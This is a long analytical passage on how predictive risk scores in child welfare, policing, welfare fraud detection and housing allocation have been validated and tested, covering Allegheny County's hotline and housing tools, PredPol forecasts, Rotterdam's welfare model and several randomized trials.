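Allegheny County reports an AUC of 75.97% for Version 2 of its hotline tool. The figure is 77.4% for non-Black children and 74.4% for Black children.

The county originally reported an AUC of about 77% to 78% for Version 1, which was too high. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) describes two mistakes in the original test. Several of the researchers had helped develop the tool.

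The larger mistake was allowing siblings to be split between the training and test data. The developers had randomly held back 30% of the records for testing, and each record covered one child in one report. A report on a brother and sister could therefore put the brother in the training data and the sister in the test data. Courts often remove siblings together, so the model could predict the sister's outcome well partly because it had been trained on her brother's.

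The developers had also chosen the model's 71 inputs using all the records, including those they later used for testing. They may have chosen some inputs only because those inputs happened to work on the test records.

Chouldechova and colleagues kept each child and each report entirely on one side of the split and reselected the inputs using only the training data. Their copy of Version 1 then had an AUC of 0.74. A logistic regression on all the available variables had an AUC of 0.70, which is sometimes reported as Version 1's. If 0.74 is the better baseline, Version 2 raised the AUC by about 0.02. The mistakes did not change any family's score, but the high figure was still used after the correction. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, a study of another way to predict child abuse, compares its model with an AUC of 0.78 for Allegheny's tool.

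### Matching scores to injuries

These figures don't address the objection that the model predicts what the child protection system will do instead of which children are in danger. To test this objection, the county linked its records to those of UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Most children in the county use this hospital, whatever their parents' income, so its records are less skewed toward poor families than data from a public benefits program. The linkage was probabilistic, meaning it joined records that probably belonged to the same child.

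Many children had several reports, each with its own score, and some injuries came before a report. The county therefore matched scores to injuries in four ways:

| | Count injuries at any time | Count only injuries after the scored report |
|---|---|---|
| Use the child's highest score | Method 1 | Method 3 |
| Use the score from a randomly chosen report | Method 2 | Method 4 |

Using each child's highest score tends to give higher scores to children with many reports, because each report is another chance to score high. Counting injuries from before the report can reverse cause and effect, because a suspicious injury may prompt the report that produces the score. Method 4 avoids both problems, so it is the best test of how well the score predicts harm. Under all four methods, higher scores were associated with more hospital visits for injury, abusive injury and suicide.

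The county also compared children in reports that met its high-risk protocol with all other reported children. It expressed the difference as an *odds ratio*, the odds of a later hospital visit in the first group divided by the odds in the second. A ratio of 1 means no association. The ranges in this table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Children | Any injury | Abusive injury | Suicide or self-harm | Cancer |
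|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.41 (1.35–1.48) | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | 1.30 (1.05–1.60) | 0.90 (0.61–1.32) |
| Non-Black | 1.89 (1.79–2.00) | 1.60 (1.41–1.83) | 2.23 (1.83–2.72) | 1.68 (1.16–2.43) |
| All | 1.73 (1.67–1.80) | 1.46 (1.34–1.59) | 1.71 (1.48–1.97) | 1.23 (0.95–1.61) |

If 10% of the other children had a later injury visit, an odds ratio of 1.73 would mean about 16% of the high-risk children did. This is evidence that the tool detects more than the habits of caseworkers and judges. But the same protocol is linked far more strongly to placement. In the county's test data, 48% of high-risk reports led to a placement, compared with about 13% of the rest, an odds ratio of about 6. The comparison is rough, because the placement figures count investigated reports and the injury figures count children.

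Some of this drop is unavoidable, since many childhood injuries are accidents that no maltreatment score should predict. The link with abusive injury is also weaker than the link with injuries in general, which is a bigger problem for the county. The developers' test of Version 1 had shown the opposite. Abusive injuries were ten times as common among children in the top 5% of scores as among those in the bottom half (2.0 against 0.2 per 100), while injuries of any kind were three times as common (14.5 against 4.9). That test compared these two groups using each child's own score. The high-risk protocol covers every child in a report, including siblings with low scores, which probably weakens the association.

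### Why the link was weaker for Black children

Critics of the placement target can explain the racial difference. If officials remove Black children on weaker evidence of danger, a model trained on removals will learn less about danger from their cases. The calibration figures in Chouldechova and colleagues fit this account. Among investigated children who scored 20, the top score, on the copy of Version 1, courts removed about 50% of Black children and 30% of white children. Yet in Version 2, a high-risk flag was a weaker indicator of injury risk for Black children than for white children.

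Other explanations are possible. According to the ACLU's audit, the household rules labeled a third of Black households and a fifth of other households as high-risk, and a flag that covers more families will usually distinguish less sharply between them. Black and non-Black families may also use the hospital differently. Comparing injury rates for Black and non-Black children with the same individual score would help tell these explanations apart.

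### Cancer as a placebo test

High-scoring children might have more hospital visits only because their families use this hospital more. The county checked for this by looking at visits for cancer, which maltreatment does not cause. If high-scoring children also had more cancer visits, something other than maltreatment would have to explain that link. This is called a placebo test because the researchers expect to find no effect.

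Allegheny County reports no strong correlation between cancer and the scores and concludes that the tool identifies only children at risk of abuse-related injuries. The county's own table does not support a conclusion this firm. For non-Black children, the odds ratio for cancer is 1.68, which is statistically significant and slightly higher than their ratio for abusive injury. For all children, the cancer ratio is not significant, but its confidence interval extends to 1.61, so the data do not rule out a link as strong as the one for abusive injury.

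This may be due to chance, since childhood cancer is rare and the county ran the test on three overlapping groups. If it isn't, the racial comparison is in doubt too. Dividing each group's injury ratio by its cancer ratio, as a crude correction for hospital use, gives 1.57 for Black children and 1.13 for non-Black children, which reverses the order of the two groups. The cancer figures are too imprecise to support that correction or to show that the original comparison is sound. The county could repeat the test with a more common condition that maltreatment does not cause, such as appendicitis.

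### Deaths and a second tool

The county also checked Version 2 against deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment that occurred more than 50 days after a report. Each additional point on the score was associated with 0.074 more of these events per 1,000 children (confidence interval 0.040 to 0.108), so children scoring 20 would have about 1.4 more per 1,000 than children scoring 1. Of the outcomes the county tested, this is the closest to what a hotline is meant to prevent, but the estimate depends on very few children.

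*Better Together?* provides better evidence that such scores can track harm. Its field experiment on a similar tool used hospital records that the tool's developers never had. Among children in the control group, higher scores predicted more hospital visits of kinds that may indicate maltreatment. Workers in that group decided without seeing the score, so it could not have influenced what happened to the children. The records also came from across the state rather than one hospital.

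### Rotterdam's gain over random selection

Rotterdam tested its welfare model only against its own investigators' findings. According to internal documents obtained by Lighthouse Reports, the model was 50% more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. If this refers to the share of investigations that find something, and 21% of recipients have some infringement, as in the city's random sample, then about 32% of investigations prompted by the model would find one.

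| Per 1,000 people investigated | Infringement found | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 210 | 790 |
| Chosen by the model | 315 | 685 |

The model would find 105 more infringements, but more than two-thirds of the people investigated would still have done nothing wrong. Some of the 315 infringements would be honest mistakes.

The result depends on which data the city used. If it measured the gain on files like its training data, where about half the cases were positive, then about 75% of the people the model selected were positive cases. Converting the odds to a base rate of 21%, as for Amsterdam's threshold, gives about 444 infringements per 1,000 people selected.

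Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who examined the model's ROC curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". A model can fit that description and still produce a 50% gain. If the city flagged a tenth of its recipients and 31.5% of them had an infringement, it would catch 15% of all violators and flag 9% of everyone else. That point on the curve is only slightly above the diagonal that represents chance. Whether such a gain justifies the investigations depends on how they affect the 685 people, which accuracy figures don't measure.

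### The Plainfield test

Crime forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of harm to a child because each specifies a place and time. In 2023 The Markup tested the forecasts PredPol, by then called Geolitica, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Between February 25 and December 18, 2018, the software issued 80 predictions a day, each for one type of crime in one box about 500 feet wide during one police shift of just over 11 hours.

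The journalists counted a prediction as correct if the police had a report of the predicted type of crime in the predicted box during the predicted shift. They enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, which favored the software. They also removed the 129 predictions whose boxes an officer had visited, leaving 23,631.

| Crime type | Predictions | Correct predictions | Reported crimes | Crimes predicted |
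|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 (14%) |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | Under 0.5% | 336 | 34 (10%) |

The share of correct predictions was bound to be tiny. With only 336 crimes to find, it would have been 1.4% even if every crime had matched exactly one prediction. It was low mainly because the software issued far too many forecasts for a small city. The share of crimes predicted is a better measure of the software's skill.

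The software made about 19 robbery and assault predictions a day, so about nine were active at any moment, spread over some 360 locations. Nine of those locations picked at random would have covered at most about 4% of robberies and assaults, allowing for overlapping boxes, while the software covered 14%. For burglary, random picks would have covered up to about 6%, and the software covered 7%. The Markup's verdict that the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map is therefore fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault.

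Officers do not choose where to patrol at random, however. Elgin's police chief, whose department had also used the software, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. Comparing the software's predictions with an analyst's list, or with a simple count of last year's crimes, would show whether it added anything to officers' own judgment.

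The company usually replies to such tests that patrols deter crime, so a forecast may have been right even if an officer visited the box and nothing happened. This is sound in principle, but it doesn't explain Plainfield's results, because the journalists left out every box with a recorded visit. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* also reports that police officials said that they had never used the forecasts to direct patrols and that the recorded visits were coincidences. A former sergeant had praised the software on the company's website and said he trained officers to patrol the boxes, but the patrol records fit the officials' account better.

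In a city that does follow the forecasts, a fair test requires what police call *dosage* data, which record when officers entered each box and how long they stayed. Only two of the 38 departments in The Markup's earlier investigation supplied any, and one sent just two days' worth. Even complete dosage data would leave a problem, because officers choose which boxes to visit and may skip the least promising ones. A department could solve this by withholding a random selection of boxes from its officers and counting the crimes reported there.

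The Plainfield test also used police reports, the same kind of record that the software learns from. It therefore measured accuracy on the proxy target and could not show how well the forecasts matched unreported crimes.

### London's four products

London's Metropolitan Police ran a more careful comparison. *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial* (Bryant, Azhar and colleagues, 2015) tested three commercial products and a formula by the force's own analysts. The trial used the towns of Reading and Slough, west of London, because police in London's boroughs were already patrolling predicted areas. For 12 weeks, each product forecast four types of crime for every eight-hour shift, using boxes that could cover only about 0.3125 square kilometers of each town.

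The evaluation defines the *hit rate* as the share of crimes that fell inside the right box, so the figure to compare with it is Plainfield's 10%, not its 0.6%. A product can raise its hit rate by drawing bigger boxes, so Bryant and colleagues also calculated a predictive accuracy index:

index = (crimes predicted ÷ all crimes) ÷ (area of boxes ÷ area of town)

A value of 10 means that the boxes caught ten times as many crimes as their share of the town's area would suggest.

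| Town | Crimes in the trial | Hit rate | Accuracy index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 293 | 8.7%–17.7% | 11.3–23.0 |
| Slough | 455 | 4.0%–10.1% | 4.8–10.5 |

All four products did much better than chance, but most of their success in Reading came from predicting theft from people in the town center, around a large shopping mall. Hit rates were 13% to 54% for that crime and 0% to 5% for burglary. Police would expect theft in a busy shopping area without software. The index can also mislead. Bryant and colleagues point out that a vendor could raise it by including empty land in the test area, which adds area but no crime.

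No product was clearly the best. In Reading, only the highest and lowest hit rates differed significantly, and the pattern did not hold consistently in Slough. The published evaluation identifies the products only by letter, under agreements with the vendors, so readers cannot tell whether the police's own formula performed as well as the commercial products. That formula gave each crime a weight of 3, 2 or 1 based on how recent and near it was, and a city could reproduce it at almost no cost.

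The records limited how precisely anyone could score the forecasts. Only 36% of thefts from vehicles could be placed within a single shift, because owners often found the damage hours later. Bryant and colleagues also cite research in the West Midlands in which recorded robbery locations were wrong by an average of 193 meters, more than the width of many of the boxes.

### What outside auditors need

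Agencies ran most of these tests themselves or decided what others could see. To check a score independently, an auditor needs four things:

- *The model file*, to change one fact about a person and see how the score moves.
- *The labels*, to calculate how often the model is wrong about each group.
- *Results from a random sample*, to learn about people whom nobody suspected.
- *The selection history*, to see why officials investigated each case.

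Of these four, Rotterdam gave journalists only the model file, so they could show whom the model rated as risky but not how often it was wrong about them. In Amsterdam, officials ran the journalists' code and returned only totals, so the journalists got error rates for each group but no individual cases to examine. Amsterdam's method protects privacy better, and it could support a thorough audit if the auditor chose the groups and could confirm which records officials had used.

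Both cities were unusually open. Feathers notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public got a full picture of Rotterdam's model only six years after the city began using it. In the United States, the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained copies of government contracts that required the vendor of a fraud-detection product to deliver validation tests. When the group asked for the results, agencies stonewalled or called them proprietary or confidential. A city can avoid this by signing a purchase contract that lets it publish the tests and gives auditors access to the model.

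## Testing whether using the score improves outcomes

A score can predict injuries well and still protect nobody. Caseworkers may ignore it, or it may pick out the families they would have visited anyway. To find out whether a score helps, an evaluator has to compare an agency that uses it with the same agency without it. If H is the harm a child suffers, the effect is:

E[H | staff see the score] − E[H | staff do not see it]

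If using the score helps, children whose cases are handled with it should suffer less harm than children whose cases are handled without it. The comparison is fair only if the two groups are otherwise alike, which random assignment achieves on average. Comparing the years before and after the score's launch is weaker, because laws, staff and the mix of reports also change.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

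The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran the trial described in *Better Together?* in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five workers decided whether to investigate each family. They could look up each child's placement score, from 1 to 20, only for a randomly chosen group of households. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The teams' notes recorded the score at least 73% of the time when it was available.

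Grimon and Mills measured harm with six kinds of hospital visit. They started counting 30 days after assignment, because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an old, untreated condition. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

| Kind of visit | Visits per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
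|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency room visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance use or exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment confirmed by a doctor | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six fell, but none of the changes is statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for injuries runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of 2%. An earlier draft from February 2025 put the fall in injuries at 29%.

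The researchers then combined the six visit counts into a harm index. For each kind of visit, they subtracted the control group's average from each child's count and divided by the control group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the children's counts vary. They averaged the six results and rescaled the average in the same way. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.050 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and the confidence interval for the reduction ran from almost zero to 0.099. For comparison, children placed in foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 higher than other children.

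The outcome an evaluator measures can also be misspecified, and this result depends partly on how the researchers built the index. They chose the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not the formula for combining them. The formula gives each kind equal weight, so a visit for confirmed maltreatment, which is rare, moves the index much more than an emergency visit. With a simple count of visits, the estimated fall was 13% and the p-value was 0.10. The most striking result, a 60% fall in the share of children with the most extreme 1% of harm, came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

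Two checks make the main finding more credible. In 11% of the cases assigned to have a score, workers tried to look it up and found it temporarily unavailable, and those children did about as well as the control group. Families also did not significantly reduce their hospital visits overall, so parents avoiding doctors probably does not explain the result.

### How the teams used the score

Teams with the score did not investigate more families, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Children they screened out later had a harm index 0.06 lower than those screened out in the control group, although this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Among children they did investigate, the share found with an injury rose by 5 percentage points, from 6%. Investigators did not normally know the score,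 so it is unlikely to have influenced their findings.

Almost all of the benefit came from difficult cases. The score lowered the harm index by about 0.10 in cases where the team's notes contained words such as "unclear" or "unknown", and made no difference in other cases.

The trial shows that a score trained on an agency's own decisions can help protect children. It supports using placement as the target only indirectly, because children benefited without teams following the model's ranking, and it does not show that placement was the best event to predict. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that the score worked mainly by reminding teams to consider family history. Giving another group of teams a one-page summary of that history, with no score, would test this.

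The findings on race are weaker. Without the score, teams investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and with it the gap nearly disappeared. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared included only about two dozen of them. Gaps in the harm index by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by an estimated 50% to 80%, but these changes could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the changes were highly significant when tested together, but the researchers traced that result to an error in how they used a statistical command.

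Neither economist built the tool, but the trial is part of a research program led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who also developed Allegheny's tool. Vaithianathan's center built the Colorado tool and supplied the trial's scores and random assignments.

### Two more trials

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. For a random share of cases, supervisors received a risk score in addition to the usual records. Unlike the Colorado teams, they acted on the score. Foster care placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

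These results are harder to interpret than hospital visits. A child in foster care is away from the parents whom callers might otherwise have reported, so extra placements could reduce new reports even if some of them were unnecessary. If the aim is to prevent serious harm with as few removals as possible, fewer reports and more placements do not show whether the tool succeeded.

In a trial in Douglas County, Colorado, the county assigned the score to teams rather than families, so a family reported again could move from one group to the other. According to Grimon and Mills, that design and disruption from COVID-19 left the trial too small to detect effects on children. Wildeman and co-authors call the score's effect on decisions unexpectedly modest, which fits their transcripts of caseworkers setting aside scores they disagreed with.

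### Allegheny before and after the tool

Allegheny County hired two Stanford University researchers to compare the periods before and after the tool's launch, but it never ran a randomized trial. Their study, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County's Child Welfare Office* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), covers children in general reports, about 31,000 reported from January 2015 to July 2016 and about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018.

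The evaluation counted an investigation as accurate if the county then took further action, such as opening a case for services, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. It counted closing a report as accurate if nobody reported the child again within that period.

| | White children, before → after | Black children, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 43.7% → 42.9% | 53.1% → 50.3% |
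| Accurate investigations | 39.3% → 46.4% | 47.3% → 47.5% |
| Accurate closures | 84.1% → 83.8% | 84.4% → 83.0% |

For all children together, accurate investigations rose from 42.9% to 46.6%. The rate had been falling before the launch, so the evaluators also estimated how far it departed from that trend. In simplified form, their model is:

rate = starting level + trend × months + jump + change in trend × months since launch

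The last two terms apply only after the launch. The estimated jump was 10.2 percentage points (confidence interval 7.2 to 13.2), and the estimated change in trend was −0.28 points a month. On these estimates, the gain would have shrunk to 10.2 − 0.28 × 16, or about 5.7 points, after 16 months. The change in trend was not statistically significant, so the gain may have shrunk less than this.

The evaluators estimate that about 24 more children a month were investigated accurately, nearly all of them white. They also estimate that staff wrongly screened out about 11 more children a month, roughly two-thirds of them Black, though this increase could be due to chance.

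The tool also showed no gain in consistency, although inconsistent use of family records had been a main argument for building it. The 11 screeners who handled enough reports in both periods differed in accuracy and in how often they chose to investigate, and those differences did not change significantly. With so few screeners, the evaluation could have missed an improvement.

The accuracy measures are weak evidence about harm because they depend on decisions by county staff and on new calls. If investigators had become quicker to open cases about white families, accuracy would have risen without any child being safer. A new report soon after an investigation counts as proof that the investigation was right, though it could mean that the investigation failed to help. The county later stopped predicting new reports because, as it acknowledges in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive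 Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a child can score high for them without being at risk of serious abuse or neglect. The same objection applies to using new reports to evaluate the tool.

The county changed other procedures at the launch. Screeners began recommending decisions instead of mainly collecting information for supervisors. The county had required a home visit before closing a report on a family with a child under 7, and it lowered that age to 4. The evaluation measures the combined effect of the score and these changes.

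### The second Stanford evaluation

For the second evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared about 20,000 children reported after late October 2019 with the same earlier group of 31,000. By then the county was using a later version that predicted only placement. They found:

- Staff investigated about 2 percentage points more children, mostly because they investigated many more of those under the high-risk protocol.
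- The share of investigated children whose families the county accepted for services fell by 8 points, although their average scores were higher than before.
- Within 180 days of an investigation, removals from home fell by 2.7 points and new reports by 1.2 points.
- New reports also fell by 1.4 points among children whose reports staff had closed.

More than three years separate the two periods, and the second includes the start of the pandemic, when schools closed and fewer teachers saw children. To separate the tool's effect from such changes, the evaluators looked at abuse reports, which the law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. Removals after those reports also fell, by 1.5 points, so general changes may not explain about 1.2 points of the 2.7-point fall. The comparison is rough, because the pandemic may have affected abuse and neglect reports differently. The share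 of families accepted for services also fell after abuse reports, so the tool was probably not the only cause of the decline in that share.

A fall in removals is hard to judge because it may mean either that early help kept families together or that the county left more children in danger. Placement is the model's proxy target, and a high rate of placement among investigated children originally counted as evidence that staff were investigating the right families. The county can't treat both more placements and fewer placements as success without another measure of harm, such as hospital records, which neither Stanford evaluation used.

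### Racial gaps in Allegheny

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap in investigations fell by 3.3 points (confidence interval 1.9 to 4.8), using 79,725 general reports made from 2010 to September 2019. The gap dropped sharply in the year of the launch and then partly returned, but the reduction appears to have lasted among the highest-risk reports.

Removals followed a similar pattern. Before the tool was introduced, general reports involving Black children were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months. Using abuse reports as a control group, the researchers estimate that the tool cut this gap by 1.7 points, or nearly half, though the confidence interval just includes zero.

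A smaller gap is not necessarily a benefit, because a county could close it by investigating white families needlessly or by ignoring Black children in danger. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince point out that nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in either group, so any change in the gap could be fair or unfair. Rittenhouse and colleagues address this by counting both missed cases, where a report is closed and the child is removed within six months, and unneeded investigations, where no removal follows in that time.

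| Per 1,000 reports | White, before → after | Black, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 15.0 → 11.7 | 30.2 → 27.0 |
| Unneeded investigations | 370 → 356 | 428 → 412 |

Missed cases fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children, but the reduction per 1,000 reports was almost the same, at 3.3 and 3.2. The researchers conclude that the tool made decisions fairer and better for both groups.

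That conclusion is reasonable if removal is a good measure of danger. But removal is also what the model predicts, so this test has the same flaw as an ordinary accuracy test. It counts every investigation that helped a family stay together as a mistake, while the 2023 Stanford evaluation would count it as a success. The researchers recognize this and repeat the analysis with substantiated allegations, again finding improvement. However, the tool's developers had rejected substantiation as a measure for general reports.

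The study also found some evidence of greater consistency, which the Stanford evaluators did not find. Racial gaps varied less among 29 screeners after the launch, and the screeners with the largest gaps moved closer to the rest. This is a narrower kind of consistency than agreement on which families to investigate.

The county paid Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, two of the study's three authors, to build the tool, and both still work with the county on other projects. They also disclose interests in a data consulting company. Because a developer benefits from measures on which the tool does well, these ties make the choice of outcome more important, though they do not invalidate the results.

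### Experiments with crime forecasts

Trials of crime forecasts often test both the forecast and the extra patrols that come with it. Patrols may reduce crime at any busy location, however the police chose it. To test the forecast alone, a trial has to compare it with another way of choosing locations, such as an analyst's map, while keeping the amount of patrol the same.

The Los Angeles trial by Mohler and colleagues, two of whom co-founded PredPol, came closest to such a test because it randomly assigned officers each day to use either the software's map or an analyst's. The researchers estimate that at average patrol times, patrols based on the software reduced crime by 7.4%, while patrols based on analysts' maps had no significant effect. But the trial did not randomize how long officers patrolled the marked areas. Officers may have less time for patrols on days with more crime, which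 would make patrols look more effective than they are. A significant result for one map and not the other also does not prove that their effects differed.

In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, used forecasts of property crime in some randomly chosen districts and conventional crime maps in others. In *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014) found no statistical evidence that crime had fallen more in the districts with forecasts after seven months. The trial could have missed a moderate effect because it had only six districts and commanders did not apply the strategy consistently.

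*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) reports a 12-month trial in Pittsburgh. The researchers predicted where serious violence would occur. Police patrolled some of these hot spots while others served as controls, and then the two groups switched. Serious violent crime was 25.3% lower in the patrolled hot spots, and the number of Black and other non-white victims was 39.7% lower. Only foot patrols had a significant effect. The researchers found no sign that crime moved nearby or that the patrols led to excessive arrests of minority residents. This is strong evidence for patrolling predicted hot spots on foot, and the model's target, serious violence, is close to the harm police want to prevent. But the control areas were also predicted hot spots, so the trial cannot show that the model chose places better than an experienced officer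 would have.

Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured the benefits and burdens of predictive policing software in a large American jurisdiction. She used quirks in how the software selected its boxes to separate the effect of police presence from the effect of existing crime. Police presence prompted by the software reduced serious property and violent crime. It also had disproportionate racial effects on arrests for serious violence and in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion. An evaluation that counted only reported crime would have missed these racial effects, even if the forecasts used only victims' reports.

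Chicago's Strategic Subject List shows that choosing a good target for a score is not enough to improve outcomes. The pilot list was meant to predict who would become a homicide victim. Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 people on it with similar people who were not listed and found that those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a homicide or shooting. The list came with hardly any services, and its main measurable effect was a rise in arrests of listed people for shootings.

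### The missing trial in welfare checks

No published trial appears to have tested whether choosing welfare recipients by score leaves them or the city better off than choosing them at random. In Rotterdam's 2017 pilot, high scorers were 13.6 percentage points more likely than randomly chosen recipients to lose their benefits, with a margin of error of about 9 points. They were 1 point less likely to owe the city money, with a margin of about 11 points, so the pilot did not show whether the score helped find debts.

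Even a larger pilot of this kind would measure only what investigators found. If the city ends a benefit because a recipient missed an appointment, that counts as a success in the pilot, even though the person may still qualify and reapply a month later. Amsterdam measured needless investigations more carefully, but its pilot had no randomly assigned group screened by caseworkers alone.

A city could run a trial by randomly dividing recipients into two groups. It would choose whom to check by score in one group and at random in the other, with the same number of checks in each. After a year, it would compare debts, corrected underpayments and benefits wrongly stopped across everyone in both groups, including people it never checked. If 6% of recipients normally build up a debt and using the score would reduce this to 5%, the city would need about 8,100 people in each group to have an 80%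 chance of detecting the difference. Rotterdam had about 30,000 recipients, which is enough for a trial of this size.

### Whether an imperfect target can beat unaided judgment

Defenders can argue that a score may improve screening decisions even if placement is a poor measure of harm, because the alternative is a caseworker with a few minutes, an incomplete account from a caller and more records than anyone can read. The Colorado trial supports this argument. In the control group, where teams could not see the score, children with the highest possible score who were screened out went on to suffer harm nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the figure for such children was only 0.1.

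Critics answer that hospital visits don't measure the harm done by needless investigations. A needless investigation can frighten children, shame parents and make a family reluctant to ask for help. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool cost about $280,000 over two years and saved the public $1.25 million, assuming that it prevented the maltreatment of about 20 children. Their calculation doesn't include the harm investigations do to families.

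How much the omission matters depends on whether the score adds investigations or only redirects them. Let N be the number of investigations and r the share that involve a real case. As before, C is the harm of a needless investigation and M the harm prevented by investigating a real case. If N stays the same and r rises by Δr, the gain is:

N × Δr × (M + C)

If the number of investigations stays the same and more of them find real cases, the net benefit is positive whatever weight the city gives to a needless investigation, because each additional real case replaces a needless one. Colorado's teams did not increase investigations, and their investigators found more injured children. The critics' objection is therefore weak in Colorado, unless the score shifted investigations toward families whom investigations hurt more.

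The objection is stronger in places where the score leads to more intervention. In Allegheny, the high-risk protocol increased investigations of high-scoring families, including unneeded ones, as measured by removals. Rittenhouse and colleagues doubt that this outweighs the benefits, since these families may receive useful services and have no obvious reason to suffer more from an investigation than others. But they acknowledge that nobody knows the harms and benefits of an investigation. A family with a high score has often been investigated before, and a fourth investigation may do more damage than a first. In Northampton, the additional intervention included foster care, which is a far greater burden than an investigation.

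The case for using a score with an imperfect target is strongest where a team can treat the score as advice, has information the model lacks and keeps the number of investigations steady. The evidence does not justify requiring staff to follow a placement score, and the Colorado result cannot be applied to welfare checks, where no comparable trial exists. Future trials could measure the effects on parents directly by surveying those in both groups some months later, whether or not the agency investigated them. The survey could ask about stress, lost work and whether they have since avoided a doctor, school or social service for fear of being reported.

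## Deciding whether to change the target, change the use or stop

A city that finds a flaw in its target can train the model to predict something else, use the scores for something less punitive, or stop scoring people. Changing the target makes sense if the records contain an event closer to the harm. A less punitive use suits a score that is informative but wrong too often to justify a penalty. Stopping is wiser when the city can't find out whether its labels measure what it thinks they do, but officials then need another way to choose whom to investigate.

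### A housing score with four targets

Allegheny County has far fewer homes for homeless people than it needs. In 2019, more than 2,000 eligible households applied for the roughly 800 places that became available in its longer-term housing programs, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). Since August 2020 the county has ranked applicants with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, a score from 1 to 10. It replaced a questionnaire that relied on people in a housing crisis to answer truthfully about self-harm, drug use and risky sex.

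No single record captures the harm of living without a home, so Allegheny County's original model combined three events that might happen within a year: a psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) reports that the combined score was barely better than chance at predicting who would remain homeless, with an area under the curve of 0.54. In August 2025 the county added a fourth target, any shelter stay or contact with street outreach workers within a year, and the area under the curve for homelessness rose to 0.68. Among applicants scoring 8 to 10, the share who would experience homelessness within the year rose from 41% to 56%, while the shares for the other outcomes hardly changed.

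The county also had reason to think the new target would direct homes to the people who would benefit most. It cites evidence that these housing programs "effectively eliminate" the risk of future homelessness. If so, Y(1), the outcome if officials act, is close to zero for everyone, and ranking people by risk gives nearly the same order as ranking them by benefit. The county does not make this claim about jail bookings or emergency visits.

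The developers also trained the updated model only on applicants who had not received housing, so that it would not learn from people whom past help had protected. They gave more weight to applicants who resembled the people who had been housed. This correction works only if the county's records include whatever led staff to house one person and not another. The same kind of weighting can correct police records for uneven patrols.

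### The weights as a policy choice

Once a score has several targets, someone must decide how much each one counts. The county gives an applicant up to 5 points for each predicted risk and triples the points for homelessness:

total = M + E + J + 3H

Here M, E, J and H are the points for psychiatric stays, emergency visits, jail and homelessness. Homelessness supplies up to 15 of the 30 possible points, or half. The county then converts the total to the 10-point scale. Two invented applicants show how much the weights matter:

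| Applicant | M | E | J | H | Three original targets | Four targets, equal weights | County's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 14 |

The second applicant gets the home if the weights are equal, but the first gets it under the county's weights. Which choice is right depends on whether another year of homelessness is worse than a psychiatric crisis and repeated emergencies, and more data would not settle that.

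The new weights moved housing from women to men. Women's share of single applicants with the top score fell from 30% to 23%, and their share of high-priority families, counted by head of household, fell from 83% to 71%. The county attributes this to a difference in risk, with 38% of men and 26% of women facing homelessness within a year, and concludes that the update does not substantially shift who gets housing. That conclusion is fair for race, where the shares barely moved, but it understates the change for single women, whose share of top scores fell by nearly a quarter. The difference in risk may also depend partly on what the records capture, since a woman who sleeps on a friend's sofa or returns to a violent partner has no shelter stay or outreach contact to record. The county refers people fleeing domestic violence to dedicated beds, which covers part of this gap.

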